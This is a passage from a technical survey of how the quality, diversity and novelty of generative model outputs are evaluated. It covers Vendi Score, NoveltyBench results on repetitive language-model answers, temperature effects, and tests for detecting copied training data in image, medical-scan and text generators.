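The original score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. A smaller $q$ gives more weight to rare kinds, and a larger $q$ gives more to common ones. The unbalanced model scores 4 at $q=0$, where the score just counts the kinds that appear, 1.9 at $q=2$, and 1.4 as $q$ goes to infinity, where only the most common kind matters. A small $q$ therefore suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can produce rare items at all, while a large $q$ suits one who cares about what a typical user will see.

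### What counts as similar

A finer similarity rule gives higher scores. If each kind has ten equally common varieties and the evaluator treats the varieties as unrelated, the narrow model scores 10 and the ideal model 40. If the evaluator treats any two items that differ at all as unrelated, both models get the same score, $n$.

Mean pairwise distance also doesn't account for overlap between features. Suppose items have a color as well as a kind, and two items have a similarity of 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. In one set of outputs, every kind is half red and half blue. In another, A and B are always red and C and D are always blue, so an item's kind determines its color. The mean pairwise distance is 0.625 for both sets, but the Vendi Score is 4.5 for the first and 3.5 for the second.

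With real images, the similarity rule usually comes from an embedding. Friedman and Dieng compared Inception embeddings with raw pixels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Aquarium fish were among the most varied categories by pixels because their photographs differ in color and brightness, while cockroaches were among the least varied because many appear on a white background. Inception embeddings produced a different ranking. Both rankings are valid, but a designer who wants a range of colors would need a different one from a biologist who wants a range of species.

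### When the measures disagree

A recommendation study from October 2026 shows how far a count of distinct items can diverge from an average distance. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) presents a system that collects varied recommendations, each with a written reason. One task was to suggest companies for Disney to buy from a pool of 6,332. A language model wrote the reason for each suggestion, and another model compared the suggestion with its three nearest neighbors in an archive of earlier ones. If the suggestion was new, it joined the archive. Otherwise, it could only replace its nearest neighbor, and only if it was better.

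The archive kept growing throughout the 1,000 suggestions, but its mean pairwise distance changed little after about the first 100. Ishida and colleagues think that the later entries added different reasons within a region the archive already covered. Mean distance doesn't reflect this kind of growth, because drawing more items from the same region doesn't change the expected distance between two of them. In one comparison on the Disney task, the full system ended with 262 entries and a mean distance of 0.318, while a simpler version ended with 143 entries and a mean distance of 0.326. An acquirer who wants many separate options would prefer the full system, if the judging model correctly identified which suggestions were new.

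The distances also depended heavily on the embedding. When Ishida and colleagues reran the Disney task once with another embedding model, the full system's distance rose from 0.318 to 0.518, although its archive was only slightly larger.

Friedman and Dieng found that mean pairwise distance and the Vendi Score disagreed more sharply on models that generate molecules. A hidden Markov model was among the most diverse by mean pairwise distance but the least diverse by the Vendi Score. Its molecules were on average very different from one another, but many were exact or near duplicates. If 2,500 outputs consisted of 50 unrelated molecules repeated 50 times each, the mean pairwise distance would be 0.98, close to the maximum, but the Vendi Score would be 50 out of a possible 2,500.

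A model can also have higher recall than another but less internal variety. On photographs of cats, Friedman and Dieng report a recall of 0.52 for a diffusion model called ADM and 0.48 for an autoregressive model called RQ-VT. But RQ-VT had the higher Vendi Score, 14.9 compared with 13.1 for ADM (the real photographs scored 15.1). Friedman and Dieng suggest that ADM may cover more of the real distribution but produce many near-duplicates within it.

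Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items. In each series of sets, they changed one property: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the categories were. They checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Mean pairwise distance did well on artificial data, but its average rank correlation with the correct order fell by roughly half on sentences from Wikipedia. On the same sentences, the Vendi Score averaged 0.77, and the best measure, Graph Entropy, which treats the items as a network of neighbors, averaged 0.88.

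Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance. This seems reasonable for large samples, where the average is already near its maximum. Going from 10 to 50 equally common, unrelated categories raises it only from 0.90 to 0.98. But the ranking of the measures isn't settled. Mean pairwise distance did better on some of the tests with other embedding models, and about 18 percent of the Wikipedia sentences were not really about their assigned topic.

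### How often language models repeat themselves

Language models have become the main test case for these measures, because people ask them for ideas, and millions of people may receive the same ones. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts distinct answers directly. It uses 1,100 requests that should have many good answers, 100 written by the researchers and 1,000 from real users. Two answers count as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names does not count as new. The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to judge the rest.

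Zhang and colleagues had 20 models answer each request ten times. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 distinct answers per request, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five answers they print, while eight people named eight different cars.

These averages are approximate, because the classifier agreed with the human labels on 79 percent of 100 held-out pairs according to the main text, and 71 percent according to an appendix. The human comparison is between eight people and one model that answers eight times, and a person asked eight times about the best car would probably repeat the answer too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how much variety users want. All eight people were co-authors from the same institution, so a broader group would probably have given more varied answers.

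*Artificial Hivemind* used embeddings instead of a classifier. For each of 100 open-ended requests, it collected 50 answers from each of 25 models and calculated the average cosine similarity among each model's answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help.

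### What the similarity scores can show

A similarity of 0.8 between two answers means little without a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a typical similarity of about 0.11, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this baseline is much too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a tone. They measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

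*Artificial Hivemind* also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. The number would be one if each model had its own cluster of answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the answers were drawn at random from the full set. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, although nobody knows what the number would be for 25 varied human writers.

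Schaeffer and colleagues accept that answers are concentrated. In their collection of 750 metaphors for time, 80.5 percent of the answers used a river. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2, but 132 of the answers offered several to choose from. Among answers that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number was only 1.9. People have long compared time to a river, so their answers might concentrate on it as well. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small human comparison, but suspected that a language model had written most of the answers people submitted.

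*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) similarly objects that ordinary diversity scores for AI output lack a human comparison. Some comparisons do exist. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests resemble one another much more than people's do, even after controlling for how the answers are structured. This and the NoveltyBench results make it likely that models are less varied than groups of people, but the size of the gap depends on the task and the measure.

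More detailed measures also change the picture of how similar models are to each other. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 279 requests with 25 measures, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. For each measure, they placed the distance between models on a scale set by two other distances:

$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{within}}}$$

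$D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between one model's answers to the same request, $D_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance between different models' answers to it, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average distance between randomly paired answers. $N$ is 1 if another model's answer is no further away than a second answer from the same model, and 0 if it is as far away as a random answer. Embedding distance gave an $N$ of 0.905, which suggests that the models are nearly interchangeable. BLEU gave 0.341, and a measure of how answers begin gave 0.115. The models mostly expressed similar content in different words and formats.

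Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with their ratings for meaning and no significant correlation with their ratings for form. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation for meaning to 0.61.

Qiu and colleagues also followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. Models repeated themselves more over time, with distances between a model's own answers falling on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. But distances between models grew on 14 of 21. Embeddings alone showed the models converging, as did an earlier embedding-based study that they cite. Asking one model for ten ideas may therefore produce less variety than it did in 2024, though asking ten models may not. Most of the 18 models are modest-sized open models, and the rest include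 small versions such as GPT-5.4 Nano, so the trend may not hold for the largest current systems.

### Is preference training the cause?

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers, and finally adjust it toward answers that people or a scoring model prefer. This last step, preference training, is a plausible cause of reduced variety. If one answer to a request gets the highest score, training can raise its probability at the expense of others that are nearly as good.

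There is good evidence that training after the base stage reduces variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which essays that people wrote with an aligned model (one that has had this later training) were less diverse than essays they wrote with a base model. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point. At the start of an answer, base models have many plausible next tokens, while aligned models already put most of the probability on a few.

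But preference training can't be the whole explanation. When Yang replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own words. This happened in both base and aligned models, so part of the narrowing seems to come from the model building on what it has already written. Qiu and colleagues found that each model's characteristic wording and formatting appear during fine-tuning on example answers, before preference training strengthens some of these habits and weakens others. They also cite work by Karouzos and colleagues in which diversity collapsed at different stages depending on the training data.

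Larger models may also give less varied answers. In NoveltyBench, the smallest Gemma 2 model gave 5.7 distinct answers out of ten, the middle one 3.3 and the largest 3.0. All three had been through post-training, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from differences in how strongly post-training affected each model.

Less variety isn't always a loss. Qiu and colleagues cite a result by Shypula and colleagues that raw diversity can fall after preference training without a fall in diversity among the high-quality answers. If base models get some of their variety from errors, as the flawed model does, removing the errors will lower the raw score without removing anything users wanted.

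### Temperature and prompts

The simplest way to get more varied text is to raise the temperature $T$, which changes the probability $p_i$ of each possible next token to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities stay as they are, and a higher temperature evens them out. The trouble is that a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and at any point nearly all of them would be wrong. Suppose that three suitable tokens have probabilities of 70, 20 and 7 percent, and that 30,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 3 percent equally:

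| Temperature | Chance of the favorite | Chance of an unsuitable token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 83% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 70% | 3% |
| 1.2 | 53% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 70% |

At a temperature of 1.5, each unsuitable token is still very unlikely, but their combined probability is high enough that they dominate the output. Any measure of variety that ignores quality would rise steadily down this table. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) therefore advises tuning the temperature carefully and warns that raw diversity is misleading when many outputs are poor.

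Developers can remove unlikely tokens before sampling. *Artificial Hivemind* tried this at a temperature of 2 with min-p, which discards tokens that are much less probable than the most likely one. Extreme repetition fell, but 61 percent of similarity scores were still above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result shows little about sampling methods in general, because min-p had no clear effect on diversity even in its inventors' own human evaluations. Yang describes an approach that switches between a base model and its aligned version from token to token, and reports that it balances diversity and quality better than changing one model's temperature.

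Changing the request can increase variety more than changing the temperature. Zhang and colleagues found that telling a model to give unique answers helped only slightly. When they kept its earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models gave about as many distinct answers as the human group. The models could evidently produce the other answers but rarely did unprompted.

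Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. Asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one embedding-based measure of diversity. But when another language model sorted the answers by their main idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that was not statistically significant. The new prompt may have produced more varied language without many new ideas.

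### Counting only good outputs

A simple way to stop errors from counting as variety is to set a minimum quality. Janmohamed and colleagues did this when searching for varied images that fit a prompt. At first, their method kept images that were either good or unlike the rest, including failures such as a live turkey when the prompt asked for a roast one. They then admitted an image only if its match with the prompt exceeded a threshold.

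Zhang and colleagues combine quality and variety in a single score, which they call utility. They imagine a user who reads one answer after another and asks for the next with probability $p$, which they set to 0.8. An answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing, and a new one is worth its quality $u_i$, which a scoring model rates from 1 to 10:

$$\text{utility}=\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{new}}u_i\,p^{\,i-1}}{1+p+p^2+\dots+p^{k-1}}$$

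The numerator includes only the new answers among the first $k$, and the denominator scales the result so that $k$ different answers of equal quality $u$ score $u$. Ten copies of an answer with quality 8 score 1.8, while ten different answers with quality 2 score 2.

This score separates the models that the Vendi Score could not. If an intact item in the small world is worth 1 and a broken one 0, the expected utility of ten outputs is 0.56 for the ideal model, 0.36 for the flawed model and 0.22 for the narrow one. (The copyist would tie with the ideal model, because utility doesn't involve the training data.)

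The same effect appears in the NoveltyBench results:

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers, but their quality was so low that it scored below the much larger Llama 3.1 405B on utility. The ranking also depends on $p$, the user's assumed patience. At $p=0$ only the first answer counts, and the larger models in the Llama and Gemma families score higher than the smaller ones. A developer who knows how many suggestions users usually read could set $p$ to match.

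These scores depend on a judge of quality, and judges seem to be least reliable where variety matters most. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from language models and from the reward models that developers use in preference training. Agreement was considerably lower for answers that people considered about equally good and for answers they disagreed about. A quality threshold could therefore remove unusual answers that some users would have liked best.

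## Measuring novelty and detecting copying

Like utility, most measures of quality and diversity can't distinguish the ideal model from one that copies its training data. To find copies, an evaluator usually has to compare the outputs with the training set. Researchers use "novel" for three different properties, and the method of comparison depends on which one they mean.

A model avoids copying if its outputs are not training items or slight variations of them. It generalizes if it has learned the reference distribution instead of just its training sample, and how well it fits held-out data is evidence of this. Its outputs are original if they are unlike anything already known, inside or outside the training set.

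Two more hypothetical models help separate these properties. One produces pure static. The other, called the inventor, behaves like the ideal model 90 percent of the time and otherwise makes items of a fifth kind, E, that are sound but that nobody has seen before.

| Model | Avoids copying | Generalizes | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyist | No | No | No |
| Narrow (new items of kind A) | Yes | Only to A | No |
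| Static | Yes | No | Yes, but worthless |
| Ideal | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Inventor | Yes | Almost perfectly | One output in ten |

The inventor gives every real item 90 percent of the probability that the ideal model gives it, so its log-likelihood is lower by only 0.11 nats per item.

### Perfect scores for the copyist

When the training set is the reference, a model that only copies training items has perfect nearest-neighbor precision, because each output lies exactly on a training item and so inside the ball that the metric draws around that item. If the model reproduces the whole training set, recall is also perfect, because every training item coincides with an output. Using held-out items as the reference hardly helps. The training set is itself a fair sample of the real distribution, so the copies score about as well as fresh real data would.

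Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020), in *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, show that a model can get a perfect nearest-neighbor score by memorizing only a small part of the training set. With $k=1$, two training items are enough if they are the two farthest apart. Recall is 1 because the balls around them contain the whole training set, and precision is 1 because both outputs are real items. Coverage would usually detect this, but it would not detect a model that memorized the whole training set.

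Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, varied the amount of copying. Their model placed a Gaussian on each training point in a two-dimensional dataset shaped like two half-moons. They started from the width with the best held-out likelihood and narrowed the Gaussians until the model did little more than repeat the training points. The Fréchet distance and the precision-recall curves hardly changed.

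Precision makes the opposite error with the inventor, scoring it too low. Items of kind E lie outside the region of real data, so the inventor's maximum precision is 0.9, the same as for a model that produces one broken item in ten. α-precision is even stricter because it also requires the right share of outputs to be typical. Distinguishing a sound new kind from a broken item requires a separate check, such as a simulation or an expert's opinion.

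Even a score chosen to measure generalization can reward copying. Thanh-Tung and Tran studied neural net divergence, which is computed by training a network to distinguish held-out data from generated data. The score is better when the network separates them poorly. They built a generator that stored 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and added strong noise to each output. This generator scored much better than 60,000 clean training digits, because the noise kept giving the network slightly different images. When they limited the network to a fixed set of 60,000 generated images, more noise made the score worse, as it should.

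### Looking up the nearest neighbor

Papers on image generators often print samples beside the most similar training images to show that the model has not copied its training data. Theis and colleagues tested this check on CIFAR-10. They cropped each of the 50,000 training images to its top-left 28 by 28 pixels, then made shifted versions by moving the cropping window diagonally by one to four pixels. For each shifted crop, they found the nearest original crop by Euclidean distance.

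In the examples Theis and colleagues print, moving the window by two pixels was barely visible but enough to make a different picture the nearest neighbor. A larger training set would make such mismatches more likely. A model that stored training images and shifted them a little could therefore easily pass a nearest-neighbor check. They suggest using a distance that matches human perception and showing several neighbors instead of one.

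They also argue that a model can overfit without copying anything. It might produce only a small fraction of all plausible images, none of them close to a training image. Comparing its samples with the training images would then find no match under any distance measure, and the samples would look fine to anyone inspecting them because a person sees so few.

Repeated outputs can reveal that a model produces only a limited range of items. By the birthday paradox, a model that only copies from 1,000 stored items has a better than even chance of repeating one within 40 outputs, while a model with a billion equally likely pictures would need about 37,000 outputs for an even chance. Thanh-Tung and Tran describe an earlier method based on this idea, which is hard to automate because it relies on people to spot the near-repeats.

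### Authenticity

Alaa and colleagues replace visual inspection with a rule. For each output $x$, they find the nearest training item $t$, then the training item nearest to $t$. They flag $x$ as a copy if it is at least as close to $t$ as that other training item is. Authenticity is the share of outputs they don't flag.

The rule is based on a simple account of copying, in which the model generates a new item with probability $A$ and otherwise adds a trace of noise to a training item. The rule will almost certainly flag such a copy. Alaa and colleagues also assume that it will almost never flag a new item when the training set is large, so authenticity estimates $A$.

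Fresh real data show that this assumption is wrong. Suppose training items lie scattered at random along a line, one per unit of length on average, and a new real item $x$ lands among them. Its distances to the training items on its left and right are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1, so its distance to the nearer one, $t$, is exponential with mean 1/2. On the far side of $t$, the distance to the next training item is exponential with mean 1. (The training item on the near side of $t$ doesn't matter, because $x$ lies between the two.) The rule flags $x$ if the distance with mean 1/2 is the smaller one, which happens with probability

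$$\frac{2}{2+1}=\frac23$$

A larger training set doesn't change this, because it shrinks all the distances in proportion. The ideal model would therefore have an authenticity of only 0.33 for data on a line.

In general, the rule flags an item when it and its nearest training item are each other's nearest neighbors. If the data are evenly scattered on a plane, the rule flags 62 percent of new items, and the share approaches 50 percent as the number of dimensions grows. Embeddings are not evenly scattered, and a hub, for example, can be the nearest neighbor of many items but form a mutual pair with only one, which raises authenticity. An evaluator therefore has to calculate the authenticity of held-out data with the same training set and embedding, and use that as the benchmark instead of 1.

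If the data were one-dimensional, records of people who were never in the training set would have an authenticity below 0.4. This affects how to read published values. For one setting of a patient-record generator, Alaa and colleagues take an authenticity of 0.4 to mean that 60 percent of patients may have had personal information exposed.

Comparing the authenticity of several models on the same data is safer. Alaa and colleagues did this with 16 entries from the 2020 Hide-and-Seek challenge, in which participants generated artificial intensive-care records from real ones. The organizers had judged the entries by how well predictive programs trained on them performed. The winning entry simply added Gaussian noise to the real records, which left them very useful for training such programs. Alaa and colleagues found that it had competitive precision and recall but was among the least authentic,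 which the contest's scoring had missed.

### Comparing distances with held-out data

Meehan and colleagues test for copying by using held-out data as a baseline. They measure the distance from each output and each held-out item to its nearest training item, then compare these distances for every pairing of an output with a held-out item. If the model matches the real distribution, the output is farther from the training data in about half of the pairs. A much lower share suggests copying, and a much higher share suggests that the model has not learned the data well.

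For $m$ outputs and $n$ held-out items, let $U$ be the number of pairs in which the output is farther away. The test converts it to

$$Z=\frac{U-mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

which is approximately a standard Gaussian variable if the model matches the data. With 100 items on each side and the output farther away in 30 percent of pairs, $Z$ is −4.9. With 1,000 items on each side and the same 30 percent, it is −15.5, so scores are comparable only at equal sample sizes.

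An overall average can hide copying if a model copies in one region and does poorly in another. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the space into regions with k-means, calculate $Z$ in each, and average the results, weighting each region by its share of held-out items. On the half-moons, this score was close to zero at the width with the best held-out likelihood and fell sharply below zero as the Gaussians narrowed.

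They also tested BigGAN on three ImageNet categories (coffee, soap bubbles and schooners). The score stayed well below zero until they had almost completely removed truncation, the setting that reduces variety to improve quality. Each category had only 50 test images, so they could divide it into no more than three regions.

The BigGAN result may partly reflect a loss of variety. The earlier model with a standard deviation of 0.5, when the real data have a standard deviation of 1, copies nothing, but its outputs fall where training items are densest. An output is therefore farther from the training data than a held-out item in only about 42 percent of pairs. With 1,000 items on each side, $Z$ for the whole line is about −6, which looks like strong evidence of copying. Dividing the line into regions would reduce this effect but not remove it.

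The test can also miss obvious copying. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, constructed a model that outputs a training point 40 percent of the time and otherwise produces a blurred version of the half-moons. The blurred points lie far from the training data and cancel the effect of the copies, so the test did not detect the copying. If copies are always closer to the training data than held-out items, and the other 60 percent of outputs are farther away in five pairs out of six, then outputs are closer in exactly half of all pairs, the same share the test expects when there is no copying.

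Their alternative looks at each training item separately. Let $p(B)$ and $q(B)$ be the probabilities that a real item and an output fall in a ball $B$. An output counts as a copy of a training item $x$ if it lies in some ball centered on $x$ with

$$q(B)\ge\lambda\,p(B)\quad\text{and}\quad p(B)\le\gamma$$

The evaluator chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much the model must overproduce items near $x$, and $\gamma$, which keeps the ball small. Suppose the copyist has 1,000 stored items. A tiny ball around one of them might contain 1 in 100,000 real items but 1 in 1,000 of the copyist's outputs, a ratio of 100. For the ideal model the ratio is always 1, so its copy rate is zero. The model that copies 40 percent of the time has a copy rate of 40 percent. The copy rate therefore avoids authenticity's benchmark problem.

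Estimating the copy rate is difficult because the important balls are so small that they may contain no training item except the one at the center. Bhattacharjee and colleagues estimate the probability of a larger ball and scale it down, assuming that probability shrinks as a fixed power of the radius. They prove that some smoothness assumption is necessary, because without one the amount of data required has no limit. Their definition also doesn't count transformed copies, such as training images with a color filter applied, because these are far from the originals in pixel space.

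### Feature Likelihood Divergence

Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, return to held-out likelihood and modify the Parzen window estimate so that it penalizes copying. Their score, FLD, takes four steps:

1. Convert all the images to embeddings, usually with DINOv2.
2. Center a Gaussian on each generated image.
3. Choose a separate width for each Gaussian, so that together they give the training images the highest possible likelihood.
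4. Calculate the likelihood of held-out images under the resulting density.

Copying matters in the third step. If a generated image coincides with a training image, narrowing its Gaussian raises the density at that image without limit, so the best width is close to zero. The Gaussian then covers almost nothing else and contributes nothing to the likelihood of held-out images. An image that is new but realistic gets a wider Gaussian, which covers held-out images nearby. The score is

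$$\mathrm{FLD}=-\frac{100}{d}\log \hat p(\text{held-out images})-C$$

where $d$ is the length of the embedding and the constant $C$ makes the ideal model score zero. Lower is better.

Jiralerspong and colleagues compared FLD with FID using a model called copycat, which outputs CIFAR-10 training images. Even when FID was computed against the test images, copycat scored better than the best real generators. FLD detects this extreme case, but it is still a single score that weights fidelity, diversity and novelty unequally. In experiments that varied two of these properties at a time, fidelity affected FLD most, followed by diversity. Novelty affected it least, unless every output was a copy.

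The generalization gap is more useful for finding partial copying. It is the FLD calculated on training images minus the FLD calculated on held-out images, so a negative gap means the outputs fit the training images better than the held-out ones. To test it, Jiralerspong and colleagues started with images from the diffusion model PFGM++ and gradually replaced them with altered training images. The gap was the only one of four measures that responded consistently to every type of alteration. Meehan and colleagues' score missed the largest alterations, and authenticity moved in the right direction but not far enough to indicate overfitting.

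But a slightly negative gap may be normal. Because the widths are fitted to the training images, even the ideal model could appear to fit those images better than held-out ones. As with authenticity, the score of a fresh real sample would be a better benchmark than zero.

### What the detectors respond to

In the FLD results for ImageNet, the better models also look more like copyists:

| Model | FLD | Generalization gap | Authenticity |
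|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-Transformer | 11.55 | −0.53 | 86% |
| StyleGAN-XL | 8.46 | −0.40 | 84% |
| MaskGIT | 6.74 | −0.63 | 80% |
| LDM | 3.41 | −0.74 | 69% |
| DiT-XL/2 | 1.98 | −0.99 | 66% |

Stein and colleagues searched directly for copies among DiT-XL/2's outputs and found that fewer than 0.5 percent closely reproduced the content of a training image. In the last row, about a third of the outputs are flagged as copies, so most of these are probably false alarms. More realistic images lie closer to real images in general, including those in the training set, so they can be flagged without being copies.

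Stein and colleagues confirmed the problem by replacing the training set with test images, which the models could not have memorized. Neither authenticity nor Meehan and colleagues' score changed much on CIFAR-10, so both must mainly measure something other than memorization. They suspect that authenticity mostly follows image fidelity, while the other score mostly follows the shrinking of modes, as in the Gaussian example. They also found that the percentage of overfitted Gaussians, an output of an early version of FLD, correlated poorly with the number of memorized images. That result doesn't cover the generalization gap.

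Stein and colleagues searched directly for copies among all the images they had generated for their study of human judgment. They used pixel distances, adjusted for how close each output was to its other near neighbors. Without this adjustment, a plain image such as a white plane on a pale sky would look like a copy of many similar photographs. Most of the CIFAR-10 models had reproduced some training images almost pixel for pixel. The search found no conclusive pixel-level copies from the models trained on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms, though some models reproduced the content of ImageNet and bedroom photographs with different pixels. It could not rule out collages of parts from several training images.

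Jiralerspong and colleagues also found near-copies on CIFAR-10, including many of one particular car that appears several times in the training set. Yet the score devised by Meehan and colleagues was +33 for PFGM++, which would normally mean that the outputs are farther from the training images than real test images are. Many slightly inaccurate outputs may have cancelled out the effect of a few copies on the score, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe. Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly, although this is laborious and requires tuning.

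### A separate score in radiology

*M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) reports memorization separately from fidelity and coverage for generated medical scans. All three scores use embeddings from a network trained on radiology images. The paper measures fidelity with MMD, where lower is better, and coverage with the Coverage metric of Naeem and colleagues.

The threshold for memorization is the median distance between a real scan and its nearest real neighbor. The memorization rate is the share of outputs that lie closer than this to at least one real scan in the reference set, which contained 500 brain scans, each from a different patient.

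| Images | Fidelity (MMD²) | Coverage | Memorization rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans of other patients | 0 | 0.970 | 0.478 |
| Diffusion model | 0.073 | 0.384 | 0.010 |
| Weaker model of brain scans | 0.216 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Artificial retina images | 0.459 | 0 | 0 |

Nishankar and colleagues treat a lower memorization rate as better, but real scans of other patients have a rate of about 0.5, because the threshold is the median distance between a real scan and its nearest neighbor. The artificial retina images have a rate of zero because they look nothing like brain scans. A rate near zero can therefore result from poor quality as well as from an absence of copying.

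The diffusion model's rate is some evidence against large-scale copying. The model trained on all 38,781 scans in the collection, including the reference set. If some of its outputs were exact copies of randomly chosen training scans, about 48 percent of those copies should fall within the threshold, as other real scans do. At a rate of 0.010, copies could then make up at most about 2 percent of the output.

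Nishankar and colleagues also planted near-copies of the reference scans among the diffusion model's outputs. The memorization rate closely tracked the planted share, rising to 0.506 when half of the images were near-copies. At the same time, the fidelity score improved, falling from 0.073 to 0.017, and coverage rose from 0.384 to 0.982. Someone who looked only at fidelity and coverage would conclude that the model had improved greatly.

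The memorization rate alone would not reliably identify copying either, because the half-copied set scored 0.506 and scans of entirely different patients scored 0.478. An evaluator could tell the two sets apart by checking how small the distances are, since the planted copies were almost identical to the originals and the other patients' scans were not.

### When diffusion models memorize

In theory, a diffusion model that trained perfectly would be a copyist. Its training task is to recover a clean image from a noisy one. For a finite training set $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible answer to a noisy image $z$ is a weighted average of the training images:

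$$\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto e^{-\|z-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

At low noise, one training image gets nearly all the weight in the average. With $\sigma=1$ and squared distances of 100 and 120 to the two nearest training images, the nearer one gets about 22,000 times as much weight as the other. A model that computed this average exactly would always output a training image. Diffusion models generate new images only because their networks don't learn to compute it exactly.

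Training time is one reason diffusion models don't memorize their training images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) identified one point in training when the model begins to produce good images and a later point when it begins to memorize. As the training set grew, the first point stayed the same, while the second came later in proportion to the number of images. If memorization began after 100,000 steps with 1,000 images, it would begin after about a million steps with 10,000. A larger dataset therefore gives developers a longer period in which they can safely stop training. Above a certain dataset size, which depends on the model, the model doesn't overfit however long training continues.

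FID would be a poor guide to when to stop, since it kept improving in the plankton training run after overfitting had begun.

Dataset size doesn't fully explain why some models copy more than others. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and the faces dataset has 70,000, yet Stein and colleagues found clear pixel-level copies only on CIFAR-10. Duplicates are a likely cause, since CIFAR-10 contains many and a model sees a duplicated image more often during training. Removing duplicates before training is sensible even with a large dataset.

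### Originality in text

For text, the usual check is to calculate what share of the word sequences in the output, say every run of five words, never occurs in the training data. This detects verbatim copying well, but a high share is weak evidence of originality. Most long sequences are new even in dull writing, because ordinary words can be combined in so many ways. A paraphrase of a famous plot could also score highly, as could nonsense.

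*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this measure with the judgment of 26 expert writers, who closely read human and AI-generated passages and made 7,542 annotations. The experts judged whether expressions were novel, made sense and suited their context. Expressions with more unseen word sequences were more likely to count as creative, but about 91 percent of those in the top quarter by this measure did not. In text from open models, though not in human writing, expressions with a higher share of unseen sequences also tended to fit their context less well.

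Requiring quality as well as novelty deals with part of this problem. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) take the harmonic mean of the share of unseen sequences and a quality rating, so the score is low if either number is low. Text with 90 percent unseen sequences and a quality of 0.1 would score 0.18, while text with 50 percent and a quality of 0.5 would score 0.5. They found that larger models and post-training improved this score mainly by raising quality. Prompting models to be more original had a smaller effect and often lowered quality.

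The combined score still measures originality by wording, so an old idea in new words can score as original. Expert readers can recognize the idea if they know the earlier work. But to tell whether a model copied a striking phrase, they would need to search the trillions of words of text it was trained on.

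## Weighing quality, diversity and novelty for an application

Theis and colleagues concluded in 2015 that the evaluation of a generative model must match its application. After measuring a model's quality, diversity and novelty, a developer still has to combine the results into one decision about whether to use it. The usual tools are minimum scores, weighted averages and the Pareto frontier, which excludes a model only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

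### Minimums, weights and the Pareto frontier

A minimum standard is useful when nothing else can make up for a model's failure to meet it. A hospital that publishes artificial patient records can't accept copied records in return for more realistic ones, so it might reject every model above a certain copy rate and compare the rest on other grounds. However, a minimum standard treats a near miss the same as a large failure. If the minimum precision is 0.80, a model with 0.79 is rejected, however good its recall.

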